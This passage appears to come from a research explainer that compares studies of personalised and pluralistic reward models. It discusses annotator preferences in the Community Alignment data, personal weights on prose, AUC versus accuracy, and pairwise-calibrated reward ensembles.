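| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or systemic critiques | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 |

Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. That share follows almost directly from the mean and standard deviation in the first row, because a normal distribution with those values has about 19% of its area above zero. Some of the other differences look more like differences in values. For example, the weights on sustainability and on cultural or spiritual reflections varied significantly with annotators' politics.

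The researchers personalised only the weight on prose. They fitted a model with fixed weights to annotators who had made relatively few choices. For each of the other annotators, they used up to 16 conversations to adjust the prose weight, then tested the model on that person's remaining conversations. The AUC rose by up to 1.1%, which was statistically significant. They avoided personalising political or moral features because doing so could trap users in echo chambers, so the experiment doesn't show whether personal weights on those features would help.

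### Reconciling the two results

The amount of data per person probably doesn't explain why one study found a benefit on Community Alignment and the other didn't. The median annotator made 67 choices in 26 conversations, so 16 conversations contain about 41 choices. Eldagla and colleagues' median of 225 pairs corresponds to about 75 choices if each choice of one answer from four yields three pairs. They trained on 60% of the data, or about 45 choices.

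Movva and colleagues used this information to estimate one number per person, for a feature they already knew to be divisive, while RBD typically estimated eight or more and also had to discover the directions. Eldagla and colleagues also tried a version with one direction, but there a personal weight can only strengthen, weaken or reverse all of the shared preferences together. It can't represent somebody who differs from others only in liking prose. Movva and colleagues say that Community Alignment has too little data per annotator to estimate many personal weights reliably.

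A real but small personal difference in weights could raise AUC and leave accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy changes only when the predicted winner changes, while AUC can also improve when a model ranks its predictions better. Suppose two answers differ only in that one has one standard deviation more prose. The average annotator has a 41% chance of choosing it, and someone whose weight on prose is 0.42 higher has a 51% chance. The predicted winner differs between these two people, but only narrowly, and a small difference on any other feature would usually make it the same for both.

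The weight on prose may also partly reflect what people asked for. Movva and colleagues' features come from the answers alone, so someone who often requests stories or letters would seem to like prose, even if everyone else would choose prose for the same requests. RBD's embeddings include the request, so its shared score could already account for this. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers who built Community Alignment wrote many of the opening prompts themselves.

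To find out, researchers could add one personal weight on prose to RBD's shared score and measure both accuracy and AUC for the same people. So far, a few personal tastes in Community Alignment seem real, and the clearest is about formatting. Neither study shows that people weigh moral duties differently enough for personal weights to improve predictions.

### Matching the share of people who prefer each answer

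Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) try to represent disagreement without tracking individuals. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, they train several reward models and give each a share of the vote. The models are pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of the vote for each answer equals the share of people who prefer it. If 69% of annotators prefer the lock-picking answer, models with about 69% of the vote should score it higher.

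They measure the error by the average of

(p̂ − p)²

where p̂ is the models' share of the vote for an answer and p is the share of people who prefer it. A single reward model has to give its whole vote to one answer. On the lock question its error is at least (1 − 0.69)², or about 0.096. Two models that disagree and have 70% and 30% of the vote would have an error of only 0.0001.

A fairly small group of models can estimate the share of annotators who prefer one response to another. If we pick k annotators at random and model each one's preferences, the models' vote is like an opinion poll with k respondents. Its expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share, and this is at most 1/(4k). Some group of 25 models must therefore have an average squared error of at most 0.01, equivalent to missing the true share by about 10 percentage points. This proves that such a group exists,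 but finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally hard.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight models in sequence, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. They used four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair, though in one of them the annotators were other models. On new requests, two to four models together had a lower error than any single model could achieve by always voting for one answer. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

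This comparison puts the single model at a severe disadvantage by reducing its prediction to one answer, when a Bradley-Terry model gives a probability for each. If 69% of people prefer one answer, a single model can match that share exactly with a score difference of 0.8. Halpern and colleagues chose their baseline because training a chatbot on a reward tends to push it towards whatever scores higher, so the minority's preference disappears from its answers. That is a good reason to use several reward models when training chatbots. But to show that several models describe people's choices better, the researchers would have to compare them with a single model's probabilities.

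A group of models could do better in that comparison if people rank answers differently. For three answers, A, B and C, the pooled odds of choosing A over C then needn't equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, and majorities can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But the models in the group needn't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose annotators split 50-50 on every pair of these answers. Half of them might rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, or all six possible rankings might be equally common. The pairwise shares are the same in both cases, although B is nobody's favourite in the first and a third of people's favourite in the second. Community Alignment could help to distinguish such cases because, for some prompts, at least ten people chose their favourite from the same four answers.

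### Disagreement between people and conflict within one person

Suppose one annotator cares only about helping the user and another only about preventing burglaries. They will disagree about the lock question every time, but each is applying a single rule, not weighing one duty against another. If many people were like this, a model with personal weights would predict far better than one shared score, and a pairwise calibrated group of two models might fit the data perfectly. Neither result would be evidence for Ross's account of what happens when one person's duties conflict.

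To study that, researchers have to vary the considerations for the same person. For example, they could raise the risk of a burglary until an annotator who chose the lock-picking answer switches to the locksmith answer. If the annotator switches at a higher risk when the user's need is greater, both considerations affect the choice.

Agreement between people isn't evidence against weighing duties either. If every annotator gave help a weight of 0.4 and risk a weight of −0.2, every personal δ in RBD would be zero, even though they would all be weighing two duties.
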